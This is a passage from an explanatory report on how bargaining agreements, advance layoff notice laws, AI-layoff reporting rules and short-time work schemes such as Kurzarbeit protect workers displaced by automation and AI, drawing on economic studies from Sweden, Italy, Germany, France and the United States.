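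The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. A basic gang for general cargo could be as small as eight men plus a gang boss, with two to four more men when the gang moved cargo by hand. If the two sides disagreed about the crew size for a new method, the men had to keep working with the employer's number while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. The union kept a ban on "speed-up", meaning an onerous workload for the individual worker.

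In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund would pay for benefits including early retirement, which the two sides could jointly make compulsory. It also guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced the available work.

The guarantee did not apply when hours fell because trade was poor, and if the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. The agreement also penalised the union for unauthorised stoppages, which could cut the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of their annual contribution.

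Only "present fully registered" dockworkers qualified for the new benefits, and the employers had no obligation to anyone who might have replaced them. The encyclopedia entry *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* explains that the fully registered workers were the "A" men, who had first call on work. The partly registered "B" men worked when the "A" list ran out. They kept ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but did not qualify for the new ones, although their jobs were more at risk.

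The deal also hurt the "A" men. According to the trade publication Air Freight News, the union complained after 1960 that employers were raising productivity by increasing workloads without mechanising. By 1963 the ILWU was demanding forklifts and faster mechanisation, and the employers were resisting. Carlsson and Stallone, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, are harsher, describing the deal as submission to a speed-up that also divided the workforce into new ranks. The ban on speed-up evidently did not settle what counted as too much work. Employers also had less reason to buy machines once they could get more work from each gang without them.

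The agreement is the clearest example of employers buying the right to automate from workers who had the power to refuse. It is hard to tell how much it protected dockworkers' earnings, because changes in cargo volume would have affected their hours even without it.

### Volkswagen's agreement of December 2024

Volkswagen's German workers had less bargaining power, because the company's main problem was too many factories for the cars it could sell. After three months of talks with the union IG Metall, Volkswagen announced that it would cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 in a "socially responsible" way and reduce its German capacity by 734,000 vehicles. It also expected to save €1.5 billion a year on labour.

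Volkswagen guaranteed jobs until the end of 2030. Daniela Cavallo, who heads the works council, said no site would close and nobody would be laid off for operational reasons, the German broadcaster DW reported. Workers gave up pay rises for several years and part of their bonuses. Some plants still lost work. Dresden was to stop making cars at the end of 2025, and Golf production was to move to Mexico from 2027.

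The World Socialist Web Site's *Volkswagen plans worldwide pay freeze until 2030* (2026), which is hostile to both the company and the union, puts the core brand's German workforce at 130,000. If the whole labour saving came from their pay, each worker would give up about €11,500 a year. That is a lot to pay for insurance against a layoff, although some of the saving may come from elsewhere, and closing whole factories would have hurt many people besides those dismissed.

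Cutting 35,000 of 130,000 jobs is a reduction of 27 per cent. Over six years, about 5.1 per cent of the workforce would have to leave each year even with no hiring, and any hiring would mean persuading more people to leave. This helps explain why the deal also meant that fewer trainees would get permanent jobs, as Raymunt (2024) reported for Bloomberg.

The agreement did not prevent further cuts. In September 2026 Volkswagen's supervisory board, on which workers hold half the seats, unanimously approved about 50,000 more job cuts worldwide. Hürriyet Daily News' *Volkswagen says cutting 100,000 jobs by end of decade* reports that these and the 50,000 cuts already agreed amount to about 15 per cent of the group's staff. The World Socialist Web Site reports that 25,000 of the new cuts are in Germany. It also reports that the company ended 10 of its 13 collective agreements later that month,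 including rules on working hours, holidays and dismissal, and planned to freeze pay until 2030.

*Einigung bei VW* (trend.at, 2026) reports that Volkswagen also said it could not guarantee competitive new models for four German plants, Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm, from various dates between 2031 and 2034. The first three came under the 2024 agreement, so their work may run out soon after the job guarantee does. Cavallo and the head of IG Metall insist that nobody has approved a closure. Labour representatives and the state of Lower Saxony, a shareholder, had blocked an earlier version of the plan two months before.

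The 2024 promise ruled out compulsory layoffs but let the company cut jobs, so the new cuts do not in themselves break it. Its main benefit may turn out to be time, since a worker in Zwickau has several years' warning and a wage while deciding whether to retrain or move. Workers at the plant's suppliers have the same warning, but the promise does not cover them.

### Does representation protect jobs or pay?

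Volkswagen's workers owe much of their influence to a 1960 law that requires two thirds of the supervisory board to approve opening or moving a plant. That power may shrink, because the board asked managers in September 2026 to propose new approval thresholds. Workers elsewhere usually have much less say, and several studies have tested whether a modest say helps.

German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, but a change in the law exempted those founded after 10 August 1994 unless they had more than 500 employees. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared firms founded up to two years before and after that date. They estimated that pay was 0.4 to 2.3 per cent higher in firms with worker directors, a difference they could not reliably distinguish from zero, and ruled out an effect above 4 per cent. They found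 no evidence of lower employment. The firms with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, contrary to the hold-up theory. However, shareholders could always outvote the workers in these firms, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a union strong enough to stop an investment.

There is better evidence on jobs from Finland. A 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation and left its form to negotiation. Most firms that introduced representation chose an advisory council with no decision-making power. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms above and below the cut-off before and after the law. During the deep recession that followed, representation reduced the yearly rate at which workers lost their jobs and became non-employed by about 2 percentage points, or 14 per cent. Output per worker rose by nearly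 7 per cent and pay by about 2.4 per cent, though the pay estimate was only marginally significant.

If a layoff costs a worker on $50,000 a year $75,000, lowering the annual risk by 2 percentage points is worth about $1,500 a year. This is probably too high, since many of the Finnish job losses would have cost the worker less. Still, it is a useful gain from an arrangement that transferred no formal power. The most likely explanation is the exchange of information. The representatives told the researchers that their main aim was to avoid layoffs, and staff may accept alternatives if managers explain a fall in orders early. The recession may have mattered too, since the effects were limited when Finland extended weaker workplace representation to smaller firms in 2008.

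A 2015 law required French firms with at least 1,000 employees to appoint worker directors. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) estimated that this lowered the share of workers leaving each year by 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points. However, only the largest estimate was statistically significant, and a simpler comparison of the same firms found an effect close to zero. The share of staff on fixed-term contracts fell more consistently, by 1.0 to 2.2 points in most estimates. There was no clear effect on pay. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) suggests that one reason for modest results is that French worker directors have limited access to the committees that prepare board decisions.

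These studies measure the effects of worker seats on boards and councils, and suggest that talking to workers protects some jobs at little cost to the firm. None of them tests a no-layoff agreement, so they cannot show what a guarantee like Volkswagen's is worth. They also provide little evidence on German works councils, which have rights over dismissals. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that these councils cover about 40 per cent of workers in Germany.

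### Who is left out

Critics argue that these agreements protect people who already have good jobs at the expense of people who don't. The experiences of the "B" men on the docks and the trainees at Volkswagen support this criticism, as does the fact that when a company cuts a job by leaving a vacancy unfilled, somebody else loses the chance to apply for it. Studies of earnings losses don't measure this harm because they follow people who already had jobs.

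*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) predicted how exposed each local labour market in Germany was to industrial robots and tracked employment there. Robots displaced manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs offset the losses. Existing workers in exposed industries had more stable employment with their employers, and young people entering the labour market bore most of the burden. An earlier version, *German Robots*, also found that this stability came with lower wages for the workers who stayed. Bargaining over automation would produce this pattern, but the study did not compare firms with and without agreements.

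However, Müller and co-authors found no fall in employment for any age group in their event study of robot adoption. They concluded that displacement depended on occupation, not age, and that young workers gained most from the new jobs.

It may be fair to protect existing workers first. Someone with twenty years in one factory usually loses more from a layoff than a school-leaver loses by having to choose another trade. When Swedish occupations declined slowly, existing workers lost fairly little, partly because fewer people entered those occupations. But this argument assumes that young people have another trade to enter. If AI reduced hiring in many occupations at once, they would lose much more.

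Workers with no agreement are the other large group left out. The figures below come from Jäger and Schoefer, except for French union membership, which comes from Mina and colleagues, and American union membership, which comes from *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026).

| Country | Workers under a collective agreement | Union members |
|---|---|---|
| France | Nearly all | 7% (2014) |
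| Germany | About 52% (2020) | 15% |
| United States | About 12%, and about 6% in private firms | About 10% |

Collective agreement coverage is high in France because the state extends agreements to whole sectors, while German employers can choose whether to join. Sector agreements mostly set pay and conditions, so even covered workers may have no guarantee against layoffs.

### Bargaining over AI

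AI clauses that unions signed in 2025 or 2026 are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on earnings five years later. The older agreements are a better guide to what such clauses need to settle. On the docks, the guarantee covered work lost to new methods but not work lost to poor trade. AI blurs this distinction. A translation agency that loses its clients to a chatbot has lost trade because of technology, and a clause that covers only automation by the agency itself would not help its translators.

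Guarantees against layoffs are also harder to keep when work disappears quickly. If a customer-service department lost half its work in two years, about 29 per cent of the staff would have to leave each year to avoid a surplus. Few departments lose people that fast without large severance payments, so the firm would have to move staff to other jobs, which it might not have. These agreements are therefore most useful where a firm has growing departments or enough profit to pay surplus staff for a few years.

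In the United States the more basic problem is that most workers have nobody to negotiate for them. Hertel-Fernandez proposes letting workers choose between the state's unemployment insurance fund and one run by a certified union or similar organisation. The chosen fund would receive their payroll contributions and federal subsidies, pay their benefits, match them with jobs and arrange retraining. Unions would also gain contact with workers they do not represent, which might eventually lead to more bargaining. In polling by the organisation that published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides.

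The proposal would widen access to help after a layoff, but it would not give a union any power over the decision to lay people off. A union with a fund for call-centre workers, for example, could not ask an employer to slow down or to retrain people first unless it also won a contract there. The fund would also collect contributions from the same people who would need benefits if AI replaced them, so it would need federal money or shared risk with funds in other occupations to stay solvent.

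## Advance notice of layoff

Workers with no union can still benefit from a law that makes employers warn them before a layoff. Notice lets people look for another job while they still have a wage and can tell recruiters they are employed. The employer gets less work from them, because people who know their job is ending tend to work less hard and spend some of their time on applications and interviews.

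### Why employers rarely volunteer it

*Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) models this trade-off and tests it on Swedish data. In the model, a manager learns that a worker's output will soon fall far enough to justify a layoff, but the worker does not know. A warning would benefit the worker but lower output at once, at the employer's expense, so no employer gives one unless the law requires it. The model assumes that employment contracts do not require notice either, perhaps because workers overestimate their job security.

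A legal duty leaves the employer with three options, which have these costs:

- giving notice: αy
- paying severance instead: σ
- delaying the layoff: w − (1 − z)y

Here y is the worker's normal output over the period, α is the share of that output lost once the worker knows, σ is what notice is worth to the worker, w is the wage, and z is the share by which output will fall when business worsens.

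Suppose a worker produces and earns $10,000 over the notice period, and notice would cut output by 37 per cent, costing the employer $3,700. If notice is worth $5,000 to the worker, paying the worker to waive it would cost more, so the employer gives notice. If it is worth only $2,000, both sides do better with a payoff. As long as the two sides are free to bargain, the duty to give notice therefore leads to notice mostly when it is worth more to the worker than it costs the employer.

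The notice requirement wastes money when it delays a layoff. If business will worsen only enough to cut output by 30 per cent, keeping the worker for another period costs $3,000, which is less than the cost of notice. The employer may then keep someone in a job that is no longer worth doing.

### The Swedish study

Swedish law requires one month's notice for people with less than two years' service, rising to six months after ten years. Many collective agreements for white-collar staff in private firms add another six months for people over 55 with ten years' service. Cederlöf and colleagues used this age rule in a regression discontinuity design, comparing people who were just over 55 when they received notice with people who were just under 55.

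The sample was 10,275 white-collar workers aged 52 to 58 whose private employers notified them of a layoff between 2005 and 2016. Employers only have to report plans to dismiss five or more people at one plant, so the sample leaves out smaller cuts. It also leaves out bankruptcies, where the agreements do not apply.

Workers just over 55 received about 2.6 months more notice than those just under 55, who received about 6.7 months. The gap is smaller than six months because some workers over 55 had less than ten years' service and some employers paid severance instead of giving the extra notice. Severance was about half a month's wage higher for the older group.

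The longer notice kept people in their old jobs for an extra 1.3 months. Over the next two years they spent 1.2 fewer months without work than the group just under 55, which averaged 6.8 months. They did not start new jobs any sooner or later, so notice mostly replaced unpaid searching with paid searching.

The new jobs also paid about 3 per cent more. Workers just under 55 took an average pay cut of 9.3 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for those just over 55. About nine tenths of the 3 per cent gain came from better pay among people who moved straight from one job to the next.

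The longer notice was worth 1.6 months' pay. Less time without work made up 59 per cent of that, severance 27 per cent and higher wages 14 per cent. The wage advantage disappeared within two years, probably because workers with shorter notice changed jobs again for better ones. By then both groups were earning about a quarter less than before the layoff, and longer notice had no measurable effect on this long-term loss.

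### Notice compared with severance

Workers just over 55 got both longer notice and more severance, so Cederlöf and colleagues had to separate the effects of the two. They used the fact that workers under 55 received more severance when many of the colleagues laid off with them were over 55, apparently because unions bargain for the whole group. These differences in severance had little to do with a worker's own notice period.

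Each extra month of notice cut the time without work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7 per cent. Severance worth about a month's salary lengthened the time without work by 1.5 months and did not raise later pay. Severance lets people wait longer for an offer, but they have to search while unemployed. Across three tests, the same amount of searching was 12 to 29 per cent more likely to lead to a job when the person was still employed.

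The severance result is the less certain of the two. It assumes that older colleagues affect a worker only through the payoff, and the statistical link between older colleagues and payoffs is fairly weak. People who accept a payoff may be those with the least to gain from notice. Earlier research on a compulsory severance scheme found a much smaller delay, about ten days for two months' pay.

### What it cost employers

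To estimate the lost output, the researchers compared firms that cut similar shares of their staff but owed them different lengths of notice because of their ages and service. Judging by revenue per worker, a person on notice seemed to produce 27 to 46 per cent less, and the researchers used the average of 37 per cent. To estimate the cost of delay, they looked at firms that had two rounds of layoffs a few months apart. People who narrowly missed the first round and left in the second lost about 0.29 of a month's earnings for every month they stayed.

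The table combines these results for the group with longer notice. It leaves out severance, which only moves money from the employer to the worker. The dollar figures assume a salary of $50,000, or about $4,170 a month.

| Effect of the longer notice | Months' pay per worker | At $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Less time without work, and better pay | +1.16 | +$4,800 |
| Lower output during notice | −0.49 | −$2,000 |
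| Layoffs later than they should have been | −0.38 | −$1,600 |
| Net gain | +0.29 | +$1,200 |

The standard error on the net gain is 0.35, so the true figure could easily be zero or slightly negative. The workers gained a good deal, but it's unclear whether the economy as a whole did. The state probably gained too, by about 0.4 of a month's pay in extra tax and lower benefit payments, though that estimate is also imprecise. These figures don't account for jobs that employers never created because dismissing people had become more expensive.

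### Two months' notice for the $50,000 worker

American federal law requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs. If the worker earning $50,000 in the earlier example received 60 days' notice instead of none, the Swedish monthly estimates imply about 1.2 fewer months without work, worth $5,000. Pay in the new job would be 3.4 per cent higher, or about $1,400 a year, for perhaps one or two years. The total gain is $6,400 to $7,800, roughly a tenth of the $75,000 loss.

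The Swedish figures are a rough guide at best. They measure the effect of adding months to a notice period that was already long, and the first two months could be worth more or less than the eighth. The workers were in their fifties, in office jobs, and better paid than most people who lose their jobs. They also had fairly generous unemployment benefits, and their employers could buy out the notice when it wasn't worth the cost. The finding that people search more effectively while still employed probably applies more widely than any of the estimated amounts, because it is based on three different methods and broader groups of workers.

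### Notice rules in the United States and Europe

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with 100 or more employees to give advance notice of closures or layoffs that affect at least 50 people at one site. If the site stays open, a layoff of fewer than 500 people counts only if it affects at least a third of the site's full-time staff. Employers may give less notice after a natural disaster or when events they could not reasonably foresee force the cut. They may also give less notice of a closure if they were seeking finance that might have prevented it.

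An employer that violates the WARN Act owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, and may owe up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government. Workers have to sue to get their money, since the Labor Department does not enforce the Act. An employer would owe a worker earning $50,000 a year at most about $8,200 in pay, which is about what it would have paid that worker during the notice period.

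States can go further. New York's notice requirement applies to employers with at least 50 employees and can cover layoffs of 25 people, according to *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

| Place | Which layoffs | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | 50 or more people at one site, employers of 100 or more | 60 days |
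| California | 50 or more people within 30 days, sites of 75 or more | 60 days |
| New York | Some layoffs of 25 or more, employers of 50 or more | 90 days |
| Sweden | Any | 1 month, rising to 6 after ten years' service |
| Germany | Any, after probation | 4 weeks, rising to 7 months after twenty years' service |
| France | Most, after six months' service | 1 month, or 2 after two years' service |

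The duty to give notice depends on the size of the layoff in the United States and mainly on the worker's length of service in Europe. A German bookkeeper who is the only person laid off still gets notice, while an American one usually has no legal right to any. For larger layoffs, European Union law also requires the employer to consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days after the authority is notified.

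Most studies of advance notice in the United States date from 1992 to 1995, and they mainly compared people at employers covered by the Act with people at other employers. Covered employers are larger, so differences between the two groups may have had little to do with notice. Compliance was also poor. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the Act covered about a quarter of the large layoffs and closures of 2001 and that employers had given notice in only about a third of the covered cases.

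### Making employers report AI layoffs

Lawmakers have begun using WARN notices to count jobs lost to AI, because employers file them with the state. Since March 2025, employers filing in New York have had to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff and, if so, which technology. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none said that either had contributed.

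Companies are more forthcoming elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21 per cent of all the cuts it recorded. The figure was 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). New York is only one state, and many cuts are too small to need a notice there, but a count of zero is still hard to believe.

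Employers have reasons both to understate and to overstate AI's role in layoffs. Blaming AI on an official form can hurt a company's reputation, while citing it to investors can make layoffs prompted by weak sales look like modernisation. Even an honest employer may not know whether AI was the cause. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, which summarises a report by the magazine WIRED, notes that companies can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, which makes layoffs hard to trace to it. If a call centre lays off 60 people after losing a client and letting a chatbot handle some of the remaining calls, no form can establish how many of those layoffs were due to AI.

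The legal tests differ as well. Since October 2026, notices to Connecticut's labour department have had to say whether the layoffs "are related to" the use of AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. California's new law, SB 951, applies when AI or other automation causes the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The call centre might have to report its 60 layoffs if it were in Connecticut but not if it were in California.

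California requires the most detail. Under the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), employers must list the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost to automation, the tasks that will be automated and the type of system responsible. The state will publish summaries every quarter. But the law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that the coverage thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same, so workers get no extra warning.

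Earlier drafts of SB 951 would have done more for workers. One would have required employers to give 90 days' notice of automation that affected 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, and to give those workers first claim on their other jobs. Another would have made employers report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The final version only asks the state to study hiring, with a report due by January 2028.

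Two broader proposals would not depend on WARN notices. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In September lawmakers were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to act on it. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Annual reports might capture slow changes that layoff notices miss, but they would still depend on employers' own accounts of the cause.

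### Where notice fails

An employer can't give notice of a layoff before it knows one is coming. A firm may learn that its largest client is leaving only a few weeks before it runs out of money. American law excuses an employer in that position, and a legal duty to keep paying people for months could push a struggling firm into bankruptcy. The Swedish results provide little evidence about such firms, because the study excluded bankruptcies.

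Other employers plan their layoffs in advance but keep them below the threshold for notice. Under California's 30-day window, a company could dismiss 49 people in June and 49 in August without owing anyone notice. Federal law is stricter, since it normally adds together rounds within 90 days, but an employer can spread the rounds further apart. AI may also lead a firm to make many small cuts without intending to avoid the law, if it automates one task at a time and lays off a few people with each.

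A third gap is pay in place of notice. An American employer that dismisses people immediately with 60 days' wages has in effect paid the penalty in advance. The $50,000 worker would receive about $8,200, slightly more than the estimated benefit of working through the notice, and might prefer the money. But if the Swedish severance results carry over, that worker would take longer to find a job and would not earn more in it. Some employers send people home but keep them on the payroll for the 60 days. Those people can still tell recruiters they have a job, so they may keep part of the advantage of notice, but the Swedish study did not test this.

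Finally, notice only helps if there are jobs to apply for. It lets job-search counselling start before the last day of work, and California employers must say in the notice whether they plan to arrange such help. But a claims handler with six months' warning has little use for counselling if every insurer in the region is automating claims at once. Even if the search succeeds, the claims handler may only be taking a vacancy from someone else. They might do better to spend the notice period training for another occupation, though that usually takes longer than 60 days.

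## Cutting hours instead of jobs: short-time work

Short-time work subsidizes employers that cut hours instead of jobs. It suits employers who expect to need the same workers again, whereas advance notice helps people leave a job that is ending. Because the workers stay, they keep whatever advantages the job has over the next one they would find.

European governments use short-time work heavily in emergencies. According to *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Landais and Giupponi, 2018), no more than 5 per cent of employees were on such schemes at any point in the Great Recession. In April 2020 the share was above 20 per cent in Germany and above 30 per cent in Italy and France. Twenty-six American states ran similar schemes that year, but hardly any employers used them, and unemployment insurance absorbed most of the shock.

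### How Kurzarbeit works

Germany's version is a negotiated scheme wherever the firm has a works council. Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld (Merkblatt 8a)* (2026), the federal employment agency's leaflet for employers, sets out the procedure:

1. The employer and the works council agree the cut in hours in writing. An employer without a works council has to rely on a collective agreement or on individual contracts.
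2. The employer or the works council notifies the local employment agency. Payments start no earlier than the month in which the notification arrives.
3. The agency checks that the loss of work is temporary and unavoidable, and that it has economic causes or follows from an event outside the firm's control. At least a third of the workforce must lose more than 10 per cent of their gross pay that month.
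4. The employer calculates the benefit each month, pays it to the workers and claims the money back within three months. The agency audits the claims when the scheme ends.

The firm must first use up leftover holiday and most of the credit in its working-time accounts. Where practical, it must also move people to busier departments or produce for stock. The agency can offer workers another suitable job, and anyone who refuses without good reason can lose the benefit for up to 12 weeks.

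A firm can normally use Kurzarbeit for up to 12 months, and can start again after a three-month break if it still qualifies. The government can extend the limit to 24 months when conditions in the whole labour market are exceptional, as it did for 2025 and again for 2026. The current ordinance, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), expires on 31 December 2026, and the limit will then return to 12 months unless the government extends it again.

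The money comes from unemployment insurance. Employers and workers pay 2.6 per cent of wages into it, split equally, according to *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung?* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service.

Suppose a worker takes home €2,000 a month and the firm halves their hours, so their take-home pay falls to €1,000. The benefit replaces 60 per cent of the missing €1,000, which brings the worker's income to €1,600. A worker with a child would get 67 per cent, or €1,670 in total. In practice, income usually drops a little less than this, because a smaller share of lower pay goes to tax.

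The employer also pays. If the worker's gross pay was €3,000, the firm saves €1,500 in wages but owes all the health, care and pension contributions on 80 per cent of that amount. At a combined rate of about 40 per cent, the idle hours cost the firm roughly €480 a month. Without the scheme, full pay for those hours would cost it about €1,800 a month.

The insurance fund pays €600 a month for each worker on half hours. If the firm dismissed one of two such workers, the fund would owe that person about €1,200 a month in unemployment benefit, the same as it pays to keep both on half hours. Kurzarbeit therefore costs the fund little extra if it prevents a layoff.

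### Does it save jobs?

Firms apply for short-time work when they are in trouble, so simply comparing them with other firms would make short-time work look harmful. Landais and Giupponi avoided this problem by using a quirk in the eligibility rules of an Italian scheme, the Cassa Integrazione Guadagni Straordinaria. The scheme replaces about 80 per cent of lost pay up to a monthly cap, usually for 12 months. To qualify, a firm must be above a certain size and have the right administrative code. Because the codes date from the social security agency's interpretation of the law in the 1970s, some firms qualify while others in the same narrow industry do not.

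The researchers compared firms with eligible and ineligible codes, above and below the size threshold, before and during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Firms below the threshold can't use the scheme whatever their code. If the recession itself hit firms with eligible codes harder, the same difference would appear among these small firms, and the researchers could subtract it.

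Firms that used the scheme cut hours per employee by 40 per cent and kept about 40 per cent more employees than they otherwise would have. For example, a firm that would have shrunk to 100 people working 40 hours a week would instead have had about 140 people working 24 hours. Its total hours would have been about 3,360 a week instead of 4,000. Most of the difference in headcount came from keeping staff who had permanent contracts. Hourly wages did not noticeably change.

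According to a summary by Bocconi University, where Giupponi works, a later version of the study found that the scheme raised the number of employees by 45 per cent and made firms 10 per cent more likely to survive. But the gain in jobs disappeared once the subsidy ended. In the medium and long run, people who had been on the scheme were only slightly more likely to be doing well than people who had been laid off.

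Research in France and Switzerland also found that short-time work saved jobs during the same recession. An earlier version of Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux's study of French firms found large employment effects. It relied on two sources of variation that had little to do with a firm's own health: how close the firm was to others that had used the scheme before the recession, since managers may learn about it from neighbours, and how fast the local administration processed applications. The later paper, *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* (2021), traces the saved jobs to firms whose revenue had fallen sharply. Firms with milder losses used the subsidy to cut hours without saving jobs.

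Kopp and Siegenthaler compared Swiss firms that got approval for short-time work with firms that applied and were rejected. The approved firms dismissed fewer people and were more likely to survive. The scheme seems to have prevented dismissals rather than just postponed them, and the savings on unemployment benefit may have been large enough to cover its cost. This comparison is less reliable than the Italian one, because officials may have rejected firms whose problems looked permanent, and those firms would have cut more jobs anyway.

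Short-time work has been harder to study in Germany, partly because the social security administration did not collect data on Kurzarbeit in the 2008–09 recession, and most firms sent their forms in on paper. A newer study by Brinkmann, Jäger and co-authors gets around this problem by using a rule change in late 2012. Firms could use Kurzarbeit for only six months until early December, when the government unexpectedly doubled the limit because it feared the euro crisis. Firms that had started by May 2012 had just used up their six months, while those that had started in June or later could continue for up to a year. The two groups differed mainly in when they happened to start.

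The extra months of short-time work saved no jobs. *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* (Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter, 2026) summarises the results, and Wolter is also an author of the original study. Workers in both groups were equally likely to be employed at every point over the next four years. By the end of that period, pay at the firms with the longer limit had grown 5 percentage points more, which suggests that firms shared the subsidy with their staff. Workers at the other firms caught up completely if they changed employer.

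This does not contradict the results from Italy, France and Switzerland, because the German study tested only a second six months of support, and the slump the government feared never came. Employers who were about to get busy again had good reason to keep their workers without help. Fitzenberger and colleagues accept that Germany's current problems are more serious than those of 2012, so the result may not carry over fully.

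### Why the length of the slump matters

Even when a slump is short, firms may lay off people they will soon want back, because they run out of cash or because wages are hard to adjust. Landais and Giupponi found that firms short of cash were more likely to use the scheme, and that the gain in survival came almost entirely from the firms with the least cash before the crisis. When wages are the problem, a worker who would lose $75,000 in a layoff might gladly accept lower pay for six months instead, but if the worker and firm can't make that deal, the firm considers only its own costs. In both cases, a temporary subsidy can save a job worth keeping.

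When the work never comes back, the subsidy only delays the loss. The worker in the earlier example earns $50,000, would be unemployed for six months after a layoff, and would then earn $40,000. The table shows what this worker would lose over five and a half years after a period on half hours, before counting any subsidy. An immediate layoff would cost $75,000 over the same five and a half years.

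| Time on half hours | Loss if full hours return | Loss if the job ends anyway | Chance of recovery needed to beat an immediate layoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $12,500 | $82,500 | 11% |
| 12 months | $25,000 | $90,000 | 23% |
| 24 months | $50,000 | $105,000 | 55% |
| 36 months | $75,000 | $120,000 | 100% |

The last column comes from setting the expected loss equal to $75,000:

p = (E − 75,000) / (E − R)

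Here p is the chance of recovery, R is the loss if full hours return and E is the loss if the job ends anyway. A year of short-time work is worthwhile even if the job has only a one in four chance of recovering. Two years are worthwhile only if the chance is better than one in two, and three years are never worthwhile.

These odds depend on the example's assumptions. Waiting becomes more attractive if a recession would lengthen a laid-off worker's job search from six months to a year, and less attractive if the worker would quickly find an equally good job. The table also assumes that the worker stays until the end, but many people on reduced hours find another job before then.

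Italy went through two recessions in quick succession, so many of its firms had not recovered by the time their subsidy ended. The least productive quarter of firms had been almost four times as likely to use the scheme as the most productive quarter. Three years later, workers who had been on the scheme at the least productive firms had the same employment and earnings as people laid off by similar firms. At productive firms, workers who had been on the scheme were doing significantly better than those laid off.

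The scheme also affected firms that did not use it. Landais and Giupponi compared more than 600 local labour markets, using the share of workers in eligible firms before the recession to predict how much each area would use the scheme. In areas with heavier use, other firms hired fewer people and grew more slowly, and productivity growth was lower. This is probably because workers who might have moved to those firms stayed where they were. Using a model, Landais and Giupponi estimate that without the scheme Italian unemployment would have been almost 2 percentage points higher during the recession, but productivity would have been about 2 per cent higher.

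Whether that was a good trade depends on what would have happened to the workers who would have lost their jobs without the subsidy. In a deep recession, a person who loses a job at a weak firm may take a long time to find one at a better firm. Bocconi University also describes the harm to other firms as modest. The trade would have been worse if the subsidy had continued for years.

### Windfalls and making firms pay

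Short-time work costs more per job saved when more of the money is a windfall, paid for jobs that firms would have kept anyway. If a firm puts 100 people on half hours for a year and the fund pays €600 a month for each, the total is €720,000. That is €14,400 per job saved if the firm would otherwise have laid off 50 of them, but €144,000 if it would have laid off only five. In 2012 the extra months of Kurzarbeit apparently saved no jobs, so almost all of the additional money was a windfall.

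The usual remedy is to make employers pay part of the cost, so that a firm applies only if it values the jobs. Firms in the Italian scheme paid 3 to 4.5 per cent of the subsidy. Under the 2009 cap of €1,065 a month, that came to at most €48 per worker per month, about a tenth of what the German employer pays in the earlier example. This may be one reason so many weak firms joined. Germany weakened its own safeguard in the downturns of 2009 and 2020, when the government took over some or all of employers' contributions.

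However, the firms that benefit most from short-time work are often those with the least cash, and charging them during the slump could push some into layoffs or bankruptcy. To reduce this problem, Fitzenberger and colleagues suggest experience rating, in which firms that use Kurzarbeit heavily know in advance that they will have to make repayments or pay higher contributions once business improves. This turns part of the subsidy into a loan. The fund would still lose money on firms that never recover, but healthy firms would have less reason to claim money they did not need.

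Raising the employer's share over time would also help. A firm could get generous support for the first six months, when nobody knows how long the slump will last, and then pay more each month. By the second year, only firms that strongly expected to recover would want to continue.

### Germany's dispute over the 24-month limit

Kurzarbeit is much less common now than during the pandemic, and manufacturers are its main users. German industry faces high energy costs, American tariffs and strong competition from China. In autumn 2025 the IAB, the employment agency's research institute, forecast that industry would lose 132,000 jobs that year and another 74,000 in 2026.

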